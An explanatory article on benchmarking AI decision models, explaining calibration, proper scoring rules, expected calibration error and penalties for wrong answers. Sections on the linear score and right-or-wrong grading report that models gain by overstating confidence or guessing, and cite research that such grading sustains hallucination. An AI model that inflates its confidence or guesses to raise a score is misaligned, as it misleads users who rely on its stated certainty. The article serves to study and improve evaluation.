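# Benchmarks for decision models: how scoring confidence changes the ranking of language models

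## What is a decision model, and what should a benchmark of one measure?

A decision model is an AI model that takes a text and questions with fixed options, and returns a probability for each option without writing any text. Programmers use them for small, frequent choices in software, such as which team should get a support ticket, whether an email is a phishing attempt, or whether a command is safe to run. An ordinary language model can make the same choices, but it answers in generated text, and a program then has to extract the answer.

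People use benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers, to compare AI models. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. Testers can also check a decision model's probabilities, since a model can be right most of the time and still be far too certain when it is wrong. Several leaderboards now score both accuracy and probabilities, and the ranking of the models can depend on the scoring method.

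### One support ticket

Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), an explainer from a website that runs its own tests of decision models, works through one support ticket. A customer writes that a third payout this week has bounced with an error code, that they have two contractors to pay by Friday, and that the company's status page shows nothing wrong. On 21 September 2026, Jevals put the same questions about this ticket to Jev, a decision model from the startup TypeSafe AI, and to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a text-writing model from Google.

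| Question | Options | Jev | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which team should handle the ticket? | billing, technical, account, sales | billing, 0.97 | Billing, with a short reason |
| Does the customer need a reply today? | yes, no | yes, 0.89 | Yes, with a short reason |
| How frustrated is the customer? | Calm, Mildly annoyed, Frustrated, Angry | Frustrated, 0.66 | Frustrated |

The two models agree on every question. Gemini's answer is a bulleted list that a program would have to parse before using it. Jev's answer is data that a program can use directly, and it includes the model's *confidence* in each chosen option. Confidence is the probability the model gives to the answer it chose.

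On the frustration question, Jev's numbers give information that Gemini's one-word answer doesn't. Besides the 0.66 for Frustrated, Jev returned an "expected level" of 2.34, which is the average of the four levels weighted by their probabilities, counting Calm as 0 and Angry as 3. Frustrated is level 2, so it contributes 2 × 0.66 = 1.32. The remaining 0.34 of probability must contribute the other 1.02, which is possible only if practically all of it is on Angry (3 × 0.34 = 1.02). Jev therefore put the chance that the customer is frustrated at about two in three and the chance that the customer is angry at about one in three, with almost no probability on the calmer options.

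The three standard question types are choosing an option, answering yes or no, and placing something on a scale. TypeSafe calls them choice, noul (short for Bernoulli, the statistical term for a single yes-or-no outcome) and score. OpenAI's *Decisions*, the documentation for a rival service, describes the same three uses. A yes-or-no question needs only one number, the probability of yes. Jevals also included a question about whether the customer wanted a refund. Jev gave yes a probability of 0.07, so it answered no with a confidence of 0.93.

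*Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026), an audit of 28 early papers, describes three features that set this interface apart. The caller writes the options when asking the question, whereas a conventional classifier learns a fixed set of labels in training. The model can answer many questions about one text in a single pass, and no answer influences another. Developers also expect their programs to use the probabilities themselves, not just the top option. The probabilities in a multiple-choice question add up to 1, so the model has to spread them over the options even when none of them fits. A job application sent to the support inbox would still be classified as billing, technical, account or sales, which is why Jevals advises developers to add an "other" option.

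### The releases of autumn 2026

TypeSafe released Jev in mid-September 2026. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) presented it as a model for automation, not chat. Almeida, who founded TypeSafe, had earlier worked at OpenAI on the research behind ChatGPT. *Google enters decision model market with Gemini Decisions API* (Deutscher, 2026) calls Jev the first decision model and reports that a million people were using it within days. By early October, investors had put $870 million into TypeSafe at a valuation of $7.5 billion.

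Competitors followed quickly. On 1 October, Cloudflare's *Introducing Clef* (2026) presented two downloadable models, Clef and the smaller Clef-flash. OpenAI opened a public beta of its Decisions API, a service that other programs can call, on 6 October and announced its general availability on 22 October in *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026). *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) covered Microsoft-Decision-1 on 13 October. By 17 October, Le Fil IA's *20 alternatives à Jev* (2026) listed at least twenty rivals, including models from Perplexity and Liquid AI. On 11 November, *Gemini Decisions API* (Choi and Yu, 2026) announced Google's service, which takes images as well as text.

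Most of these companies published a comparison in which their own model came out ahead. Smith reports that Microsoft found Decision-1 to be the most accurate model across 36 benchmarks and nearly 150,000 questions. According to Deutscher, Google said its model beat Jev and OpenAI's service on seven of nine benchmarks. Perplexity's model scored 85.71% to Jev's 84.51% on a set of tests that Perplexity had put together. Cloudflare's figures, which Le Fil IA also reports, are the most informative because they show how much the choice of questions affects which model wins. On BANKING77, where a model sorts customers' banking queries, Clef scored 94.20 and Jev 79.74 on F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Jev led Clef by 78.3 to 48.0.

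Decision models are a new product category built from older techniques. In label-probability classification, a programmer gives a language model some candidate labels and reads off the probability of each as the next word, instead of letting the model write. The reject option lets a classifier decline a case instead of guessing. A model cascade sends every case to a cheap model first and uses an expensive one only when the cheap one has low confidence. Tang and Zheng trace decision models back to all of these techniques and see the novelty mainly in the packaging: options that the caller defines, output that always fits them, shared processing of many questions, and a probability that other software can use directly.

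### Acting and deferring

A program turns a probability into an action using a *threshold*, the confidence above which it acts on the model's answer. Below the threshold it can *defer*, which means passing the case to a person or a stronger model. In Jevals' sample code for the support ticket, the program answers a customer first if the probability of "needs a reply today" exceeds 0.9. Jev returned 0.89, so the program would not have answered this customer first.

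In *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), Box, a document management company, describes how its software classifies business documents, sends routine ones to the next step and sends lower-confidence ones to human reviewers. Box tested the Decisions API on 30 certificates of insurance and found it as accurate as OpenAI's text-writing service and about five times as fast. The speed difference is believable on 30 cases, but equal accuracy is harder to establish because one error changes the measured accuracy by more than three percentage points.

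The threshold should depend on how bad mistakes are. Suppose a person needs one minute to check a ticket, and a ticket that reaches the wrong team wastes four. If the model's confidence is p, and answers at that confidence are right a fraction p of the time, then acting without a check wastes 4 × (1 − p) minutes on average. That is less than one minute whenever p is above 0.75. In general, the threshold is 1 − c/m, where c is the time a check takes and m is the time a mistake wastes. If a mistake wasted 100 minutes, the program should act without a check only when p is above 0.99.

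TypeSafe's sales argument, as Almeida puts it, is that a model which is right 95% of the time cannot automate a task if it gives no sign of which answers are wrong. That is too strong for the tickets, where acting on every answer would waste 0.2 minutes per ticket, far less than checking them all. The argument holds where mistakes do serious harm, as in another Jevals example. A coding agent is about to run a command that can overwrite other people's work, and Jev has to choose between running it, asking a person and blocking it. Jev put 0.50 on asking and 0.49 on blocking, which left only about 0.01 for running the command. A program that looked only at the top answer's confidence of 0.50 would miss that the doubt is almost entirely about which of two cautious responses to pick.

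To be useful, deferral also needs a fallback that can correct the decision model's errors. In one early study that Tang and Zheng reviewed, the stronger fallback model tended to repeat the decision model's confident errors, so it could correct little.

### Two models, ten answers

All of this assumes that a model's probabilities match how often it is right. Suppose two decision models sort the same ten tickets and agree on the team for each one. Both get seven right, so they have the same accuracy and differ only in their confidence.

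| Tickets | Right answers | Model A's confidence | Model B's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 6 to 10 | 3 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

*Calibration* is agreement between a model's confidence and how often its answers are right. Model A is calibrated because 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right, as are 60% of those it gives at 60%. Model B shows *overconfidence*, meaning that its average confidence, 93.5%, is higher than the share of its answers that are right, 70%.

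At the threshold of 0.75, the program acts on Model A's answers for the first five tickets and sends one to the wrong team, which wastes four minutes. A person checks the other five, which takes five minutes, for a total of nine. All of Model B's answers clear the threshold, so the program acts on all ten and sends three tickets to the wrong team, which wastes twelve minutes. Checking all ten by hand would have taken ten minutes, so the company would have been better off not using Model B, even though its answers are the same as Model A's.

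*Discrimination* is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The two models discriminate equally well, because both give their higher confidence to the same five tickets. A programmer who noticed the problem could raise the threshold for Model B to 0.95 and get the same nine minutes. A model with the opposite problem gives all ten answers a confidence of 0.70 and gets seven right. It is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so no threshold can separate its safer tickets from its riskier ones, and the best policy is to check all ten.

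(Ten answers are enough for the arithmetic and for nothing else. A model that is truly right 80% of the time will get exactly four out of five only about 41% of the time, so real tests of calibration need many more questions.)

*Abstention* means that the model itself picks an "I don't know" option included in the question. It differs from deferral, where the model gives an ordinary answer and the program decides not to use it, based on the number attached to the answer. An "other" option is not a substitute for "I don't know", because picking "other" makes a claim about the ticket that can be wrong.

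### What else a benchmark can measure

Accuracy, calibration and discrimination all affect those nine or twelve minutes, and a benchmark can measure each of them. A program that calls a model thousands of times a day also needs *consistency*. Jev does not always give the same answer to the same input. Tang and Zheng cite one study in which 4 of 510 labels changed on an identical repeat, and another, by Sun and colleagues, in which at most 1.33% of decisions changed across 300 questions. These changes are rare, but the decision in a case near the threshold could change from one day to the next. Wording can matter much more. When Sun and colleagues changed the names of yes-or-no options, one open decision model's decisions flipped 19.5% of the time and another's flipped 76.9% of the time. To measure consistency, a benchmark has to repeat questions and vary their wording.

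Published figures for speed differ widely. Almeida claims that Jev is 40 to 200 times faster than frontier text-writing models of the same ability, which he says take 3 to 329 seconds to respond. Jevals measured median times of 0.44 to 0.48 seconds for Jev and 0.53 to 2.21 seconds for six text-writing models, so Jev was at most about five times faster. The choice of comparison models probably explains most of the difference, since all six in Jevals had median times below Almeida's 3-second minimum. Jevals also found that a thousand decisions cost between $0.029 and $0.043 with Jev and between $0.023 and $1.50 with the text-writing models, so the cheapest of those cost less than Jev.

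Response time also depends on where the measurement starts and stops. For Gemini Decision 1, the model behind Google's service, Deutscher quotes 50 to 100 milliseconds of computing time but 150 to 250 milliseconds from request to answer. The number of questions per request matters too. In a study of contracts that Tang and Zheng cite, asking Jev for 17 labels at once instead of one raised the median time only from 1.15 to 1.22 seconds. Grouping questions this way saves a lot of time for a user with many questions about each document, but it doesn't help an agent that must finish one decision before it can start the next, so the agent's delays add up. Smith repeats Microsoft's example, in which an extra 100 milliseconds on each of 20 successive decisions makes a job two seconds longer.

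A leaderboard can list time and cost in separate columns and let readers weigh them. Many prefer to combine accuracy and confidence into a single number, as the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis does in its Decision Index. This requires a scoring rule, a formula that turns a stated probability and the true outcome into a score. Model B would beat Model A under some scoring rules.

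## Which scoring rules reward overconfidence?

Model A and Model B gave the same ten answers, so a rule can rank one above the other only because of their confidence. The rule most people would probably write down for scoring probabilities ranks the overconfident Model B first.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that a weather forecaster often finds the scoring system easier to analyse than the weather, and may then "forecast something other than what he thinks will occur". A *proper scoring rule* removes the incentive to do this. Gneiting and Raftery (2005; journal version 2007), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define it using the expected score, the average score over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A rule is proper if no other stated probability has a better expected score than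 the forecaster's real one, and strictly proper if every other stated probability has a worse expected score.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Take a single yes-or-no question where the true probability of yes is q and the model states p. The Brier score is the squared gap between p and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. The gap is 1 − p with probability q, and p with probability 1 − q:

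expected Brier score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) comes from the uncertainty of the question, and the model cannot change it. The other term, (p − q)², is zero when p = q and positive everywhere else, so the Brier score is strictly proper. An overconfident model that outputs 0.9 when the true probability is 0.7 scores 0.04 worse on average than one that outputs 0.7.

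The logarithmic score, or log score, depends only on the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Written as a penalty, it is −ln p if the answer is yes and −ln(1 − p) if it is no. The expected penalty is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and its slope with respect to p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)). The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the expected penalty is smallest only when p = q, which makes the log score strictly proper too.

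Brier's original formula adds up the squared gaps for all the options, so it runs from 0 to 2. On a yes-or-no question, it gives exactly twice the score above. With more options, it also depends on how the model splits the remaining probability among the answers it didn't choose. When Jev rated the frustrated customer, it put 0.66 on Frustrated and about 0.34 on Angry. If the customer was really angry, the Brier score of the chosen answer is 0.66² = 0.44, and the score over all options is 0.87. If the customer was really calm, the chosen answer still scores 0.44, but the score over all options rises to 1.55 because Jev gave Calm almost no probability.

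Brier applied the score over all options to ten actual rain forecasts. It rained on three of the ten occasions. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42, and forecasting 20% every time would have scored 0.44. Forecasting 0% every time would have been right on seven of the ten occasions but scored 0.60. The real forecasters scored 0.19 because they could often tell a wet day from a dry one. However, they were overconfident in a longer series of 85 forecasts, where it rained on only half of the occasions when they gave a chance of 80% or more.

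### The linear score

The linear score, which gives a model the probability it placed on the correct answer, is not proper, because a model can raise its expected score by overstating its confidence. Suppose a model's real probability for yes is 60%. If it states 60%, it scores 0.6 when the answer is yes and 0.4 when the answer is no, so its expected score is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If it states 100%, it scores 1 when the answer is yes and 0 when the answer is no, so its expected score is 0.60.

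The same is true at any confidence above 50%, not just 60%, because the expected linear score, (1 − q) + (2q − 1)p, rises with p whenever q is above one half. A model that is 51% sure therefore maximizes its expected score by claiming certainty. With more than two options, the best strategy is to assign all the probability to the most likely one. A developer trying to climb a leaderboard based on this score would round every probability to 0 or 1, and a program could then no longer use a threshold to find the risky cases.

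The table shows the effect on the ten tickets and adds Model C, which gives the same answers as the other two models but states 100% confidence every time. Each score is an average over the ten tickets, and the yes-or-no event is whether the chosen answer is right.

| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong (higher is better) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Linear (higher is better) | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
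| Brier, chosen answer (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Log penalty (lower is better) | 0.59 | 0.85 | infinite |

The linear score exactly reverses the order that the Brier and log scores give.

Testers sometimes rescale a score so that a simple reference forecast gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such "skill scores" are generally improper, even when the original score is proper. For the Brier score, the advantage from hedging shrinks towards zero as the number of questions grows, so on a large benchmark this matters much less than the linear score's flaw, which remains however many questions there are.

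### What a confident mistake costs

The Brier and log scores agree that honesty is best, but they disagree widely about how bad it is to be confident and wrong.

| Confidence in a wrong answer | Brier, chosen answer | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

The Brier score penalizes a mistake made at 99.9% confidence only slightly more than one made at 99%. The log score penalizes it 50% more, and it gives a single mistake at 100% confidence an infinite penalty, which puts the model in last place. Whether that is appropriate depends on the use. Last place may be too harsh for a router that sends 1 in 1,000 tickets to the wrong team with total certainty, since the mistake is only a nuisance, but a model may deserve it for being totally certain that a destructive command is safe to run when it isn't.

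The log penalty for a wrong answer given with 100% confidence is infinite, so benchmarks clip extreme probabilities, replacing them with slightly less extreme ones. The choice of clipping value can change which model ranks higher. Suppose two models answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The first gives 99% confidence every time and is right on 990, so its average log penalty is 0.056. The second gives 100% confidence every time and is right on 995, so its average is 0.005 times the clipped penalty for a wrong answer. If the benchmark clips at 0.001, that penalty is 6.9 and the second model ranks higher, with an average of 0.035. If it clips at one in a million, the penalty is 13.8 and the second model ranks lower, with an average of 0.069.

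Both values are in use. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training forecasting agents, describes a floor of 0.001, and *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) clips at one in a million. Sometimes the value is a software default that nobody chose deliberately. According to *sklearn.metrics.log_loss*, a documentation page for the widely used software library scikit-learn, version 1.2 replaced a fixed default of 10⁻¹⁵ with one that depends on the number format of the probabilities. A forecast that gives the actual outcome zero probability then receives a log loss of about 36 if the file stores 64-bit numbers and about 16 if it stores 32-bit numbers.

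Clipping can also make the log score reward overconfidence. *AlphaBet* notes that the score is no longer exactly proper once there is a floor under the probability of the outcome. If the real chance of no is 0.2% and the floor is 0.001, reporting that chance honestly has an expected penalty of 0.0144, while claiming that yes is certain has one of 0.0138. The gain is tiny, and it disappears on yes-or-no questions if the benchmark also caps high probabilities at 0.999. The Brier score avoids this problem because it needs no floor.

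Errors in the answer key are a bigger worry. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) proves in a simple model that, when some outcomes are mislabelled, stating the true probability no longer gives the best expected log score. The same is true of every strictly proper rule, because the best expected score comes from stating the probability of the recorded answer. But the effect is much larger for the log score than for the Brier score. Suppose the key is wrong on 1% of questions and a model is always certain and always right. Its Brier score is 0.01, compared with 0.0099 if it had stated 99% confidence. Its log penalty, with probabilities clipped at one in a million, is 0.138, compared with 0.056 at 99% confidence. On a benchmark with imperfect labels, the log score partly measures which models happened to be certain about the mislabelled questions.

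The log score depends only on the probability a model gives to the true option, which is the best argument for using it. Suppose two models choose among four options and both give the true one 0.4. The first puts the remaining 0.6 on a single wrong option, and the second spreads it evenly over all three. Both get the same log score, but the Brier score over all options, where lower is better, is 0.72 for the first and 0.48 for the second. Gneiting and Raftery report the statistician José Bernardo's view that only the probability near the truth should count, and call it debatable. For decision models, the Brier score's ranking seems better, because the first model picks the wrong option and the second picks the right one.

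The Brier and log scores also differ in a way that matters when a leaderboard scores only the chosen answer. Under either score alone, a model could get a perfect result by picking an option that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence in it. The natural fix is to add a point for a correct answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares the two scores with this point added, for training language models. With the Brier score, an honest model's expected total is q², where q is the probability that its answer is right, so a likelier answer always earns more. With the log score, a likelier answer can earn less. An answer with a 25% chance of being right has an expected total of −0.31, while one that is certainly wrong, at 0% confidence, gets 0.

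### Right-or-wrong grading

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, without collecting a probability. Gneiting and Raftery classify this rule as proper but not strictly proper, because an honest forecast has the best expected score but ties with any other forecast that has the same top option. Overstating confidence in that option therefore neither raises nor lowers the score, which is why Models A, B and C tie.

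Counting only correct answers rewards overconfidence even more when a model can decline to answer. Suppose a model faces 100 questions with four options each, and can answer 60 correctly but can only guess at random on the other 40. If it declines to answer those 40, it scores 60. Guessing adds 10 correct answers on average, which raises its score to 70 but also gives its user 30 wrong answers. Ten points can move a model from far down a leaderboard to first place.

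*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep stating plausible falsehoods because right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Guessing is the correct strategy under this grading, because a random date has about 1 chance in 365 of earning the point and "I don't know" has none. The researchers also give a short general proof that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer key.

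Kalai and colleagues trace the falsehoods themselves to pretraining, when a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Some facts in that text, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Yet pretrained models are often well calibrated. This follows from the mathematics above, because the standard pretraining objective is the log score applied to text. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely after pretraining, but much less closely after reinforcement learning.

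"Why Language Models Hallucinate" surveys ten prominent benchmarks as evidence that benchmarks sustain hallucination. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know": GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BBH, the hardest part of MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, and its rubric may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains falsehoods. Language models also grade answers on three of the other nine, so a confident wrong answer can sometimes be marked correct.

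The incentive is beyond dispute, but a survey can't show how much of models' overconfidence comes from it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, measured overconfidence on multiple-choice questions at successive training stages of four open models. Overconfidence rose by an average of 9.3 percentage points when developers trained the models on preferences between answers, while accuracy barely changed. Preference training doesn't use benchmark scores directly, so right-or-wrong grading is probably not the only cause.

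### Penalties for wrong answers

The old remedy, familiar from school examinations, is to take points off for mistakes. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer lose k points, and "I don't know" earn 0. A model that is right with probability p expects p − k(1 − p) from answering. That is above zero only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the benchmark sets t = k/(1 + k), which gives

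k = t/(1 − t)

The penalty is 1 at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 and 9 at t = 0.9. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for t = 0.75, which doesn't fit their own formula. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.)

The support ticket example, where a mistake wasted four minutes and the threshold was 0.75, already follows this rule. Acting on a right answer saves one minute compared with checking the ticket, and acting on a wrong one loses three. Model A, with four right answers and one wrong above the threshold, scores 4 − 3 = 1. Model B, with seven right and three wrong, scores 7 − 9 = −2. Each score is the number of minutes the model saved compared with checking every ticket by hand.

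Researchers write the same rule in several ways. Here are three of them at t = 0.75:

| Version | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues, 2025 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Kalai and colleagues, 2026 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) divides the 2025 points by four, and the 2026 version then adds 0.75 to every outcome. These changes of scale don't affect when a model should answer, but they do affect how large the gap between two models looks. If a leaderboard averages over several thresholds, the scale also determines which threshold affects the average most. A mistake at t = 0.9 loses nine points on the first scale and 0.9 on the second.

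### Stating the rule in the question

If a test penalizes wrong answers without stating the penalty, test-takers can't tell how cautious to be. A model built for a penalty of 1 will answer too often when the penalty is 9, and one built for 9 will abstain too often when it is 1. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the confidence threshold in each question, along with the points for each outcome. They cite India's engineering and medical entrance exams, and earlier versions of the American SAT, as tests that stated their penalties. They also want mainstream benchmarks such as SWE-bench to adopt the change, because a separate hallucination test would have little effect while many leaderboards still reward guessing.

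The four published the argument in *Nature* in 2026, in an article that Georgia Tech announced under the same title, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*. Their prompt is an *open rubric*, meaning that the question includes the scoring rule. They ask the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below a threshold, such as 75%, and explain that an abstention counts as 75% correct. According to Moon's summary of their case study, four leading models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all of them scored worse than a model that abstained on every question.

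Moon then tested the rule on 12 versions of four much smaller open models, using 1,000 short factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, all 12 did worse than if they had always abstained, losing between 0.23 and 1.08 points per question on the 2025 scale. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should make a model more cautious, but abstention fell by 5.5 percentage points. An added instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" had a huge effect on abstention, but the threshold still made almost no difference with that instruction. If a benchmark reported only how often these models abstained, readers could easily mistake a reaction to wording for good judgement.

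Results from models this small may reveal little about the best ones, but larger models have trouble too. Moon cites an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o, told to answer whenever it was at least 10% confident, abstained on 47% of the questions. A model can fail in this way because it can't estimate its chance of being right, or because it doesn't compare that estimate with the threshold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that its own scoring rule gives a model an incentive but not the ability to estimate its chances.

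Training might get models to adjust to the threshold where prompting doesn't, but the results so far are mixed. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier method failed to produce different behaviour for different thresholds, and presents a new one meant to do so. Moon trained one model on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a threshold it hadn't been trained on, though it should answer more when the threshold is more lenient. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 it still did no better than if it had always abstained.

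OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page about the 2025 paper, argues that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no answer that anyone could find, so even better models will sometimes need to abstain. Some evidence also suggests that accuracy and restraint are separate skills. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found no positive correlation between accuracy and calibration among several leading models, and that OpenAI's GPT models owed their advantage more to controlling hallucinations than to accuracy. Penalties for wrong answers would therefore probably have helped OpenAI's own models at the time. That is a reason to check the arithmetic in OpenAI's proposal, and the arithmetic is correct.

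Kalai and colleagues also concede that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude, because it treats minor and serious errors alike. Ideally the penalty would match the harm a mistake causes, but that harm varies between users, so any threshold chosen for a benchmark is somewhat arbitrary. They argue that an arbitrary threshold is still fair as long as everyone can see it.

Decision models make much of this easier because they return a probability, so the benchmark can apply the threshold itself instead of relying on the model to follow an instruction. The benchmark can also average the score over every threshold from 0 to 1. Under the second version in the table, a right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong one scores −t, and an answer with confidence below t counts as an abstention. Averaged over all thresholds, an answer with confidence p scores p − p²/2 if it is right and −p²/2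 if it is wrong. Over a whole benchmark, the average is accuracy minus the Brier score of the chosen answer, divided by two. Artificial Analysis bases its Decision Score on the same difference.

Gneiting and Raftery describe a general result due to the statistician Mark Schervish. Practically every proper rule for yes-or-no events is a weighted mix of scores at different probability thresholds for acting, and the rules differ only in the weights. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score weights a threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), so 0.99 counts about 25 times as much as 0.5. Most of that weight falls on thresholds that don't matter to a company whose mistakes waste four minutes, but the log score is closer to what a company needs if its mistakes waste 100 minutes and it should act only above 0.99.

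## Can calibration error alone rank models?

Many papers and leaderboards report calibration separately, as the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. ECE can't rank models by itself, because a model can get a perfect score of zero even if its confidences are useless for deciding which answers to trust.

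### Computing the error

The tester divides the scale from 0 to 1 into intervals called bins, often ten or fifteen of equal width, and puts each answer into the bin that contains its confidence. The gap in a bin is the difference between the mean confidence and the share of right answers, ignoring the sign. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. For Model B, the overconfident sorter of ten support tickets, only two of ten bins contain any answers:

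| Bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.150 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 5 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.085 |

Model B's ECE is 0.150 + 0.085 = 0.235. Model A's is zero, because its confidence matches its accuracy in both of its bins.

The sorter that states 70% confidence for all ten tickets, here called Model D, also has an ECE of zero, because its answers all fall into one bin where the mean confidence and the accuracy are both 0.70. Yet its confidence is no help in choosing which tickets to check. Even a model that guesses at random among four options will have an ECE close to zero on a large benchmark if it always states 25% confidence.

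*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) found that Jev classified 96.5% of the film reviews in the IMDB data set correctly, with an ECE of 0.019. If Jev had reported 100% confidence in every answer, its ECE would still have been only 0.035.

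(Some papers use the midpoint of each bin in place of the mean confidence, as *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) does. Model D then scores 0.05 instead of zero, but so does Model A.)

### What the Brier score adds

The Brier score separates Model A from Model D, and a little algebra shows why. Take a group of answers with the same confidence p, of which a fraction a are right. Their average Brier score is (p − a)² + a(1 − a), by the same steps as for a single question. In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the second part further. Averaged over all the groups, a(1 − a) equals ā(1 − ā) minus the average of (a − ā)², where ā is the model's overall accuracy. This gives

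Brier score = average of (p − a)² − average of (a − ā)² + ā(1 − ā)

The first term measures miscalibration. The second measures discrimination, because it grows as the accuracy of the groups spreads out, and it lowers the score. The third depends only on overall accuracy. (The formula is exact when all the answers in a group have the same confidence. Wide bins leave a small remainder.)

The table applies it to the ten tickets. Model C states 100% confidence every time. Model E, which is new, gives the same answers as the others but states higher confidence on the five tickets where it is less often right.

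| Model | Confidence on tickets 1–5 and 6–10 | ECE | Calibration term | Discrimination term | Brier score, chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80, 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| B | 0.97, 0.90 | 0.235 | 0.059 | 0.010 | 0.259 |
| C | 1, 1 | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.300 |
| D | 0.70, 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| E | 0.62, 0.78 | 0.180 | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.232 |

The accuracy term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in every row. ECE captures roughly what the calibration term does and leaves out the other two terms. The small difference of 0.010 between Models A and D corresponds to the minute that Model A saved its user on ten tickets, while Model D's user had to check them all.

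Model E has the same discrimination score as Model A, because the score depends only on how far the groups' accuracies differ. That makes some sense, since a programmer who knew that Model E's confidence was backwards could reverse it.

### Bins, sample size and pooling

Model E also shows how much ECE depends on the choice of bins. With five bins instead of ten, 0.62 and 0.78 fall into the same bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.70. The ECE drops from 0.18 to zero, even though the model is less accurate when it is more confident.

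The choice of bins rarely matters this much with real data. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, tested Laya, an open decision model, on 1,065 questions that a language model had written and labelled. Laya's ECE, averaged over question types, rose from 0.133 with five bins to 0.156 with twenty. Two recalibrated versions kept their places in the ranking under all five binning rules tested. Binning matters more when a model states its confidence using only a few round numbers. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), the ECE of the text-writing model GPT-5.2 on a set of exam questions differed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins. The difference arose because most of its stated confidences were values such as 90, 95 and 100, so small changes to the bins moved many answers at once.

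Even a perfectly calibrated model usually looks miscalibrated on a small sample, because ECE counts chance deviations in either direction as errors. If Model A really is right 80% of the time at 0.80 and 60% of the time at 0.60, its expected ECE on ten tickets is about 0.15, so its score of zero was luck. On 1,000 tickets, its expected ECE would be about 0.016.

Sample size can reverse a comparison of calibration errors. On 25 yes-or-no questions, Laya had an ECE of 0.154, almost three times its 0.054 on 681 questions with three to five options. Khan and Misri simulated a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences. Its ECE exceeded 0.195 on the small group in 5% of simulations, and exceeded 0.052 on the large group equally often. Laya's 0.154 is therefore compatible with perfect calibration, but its 0.054 is slightly too high to be.

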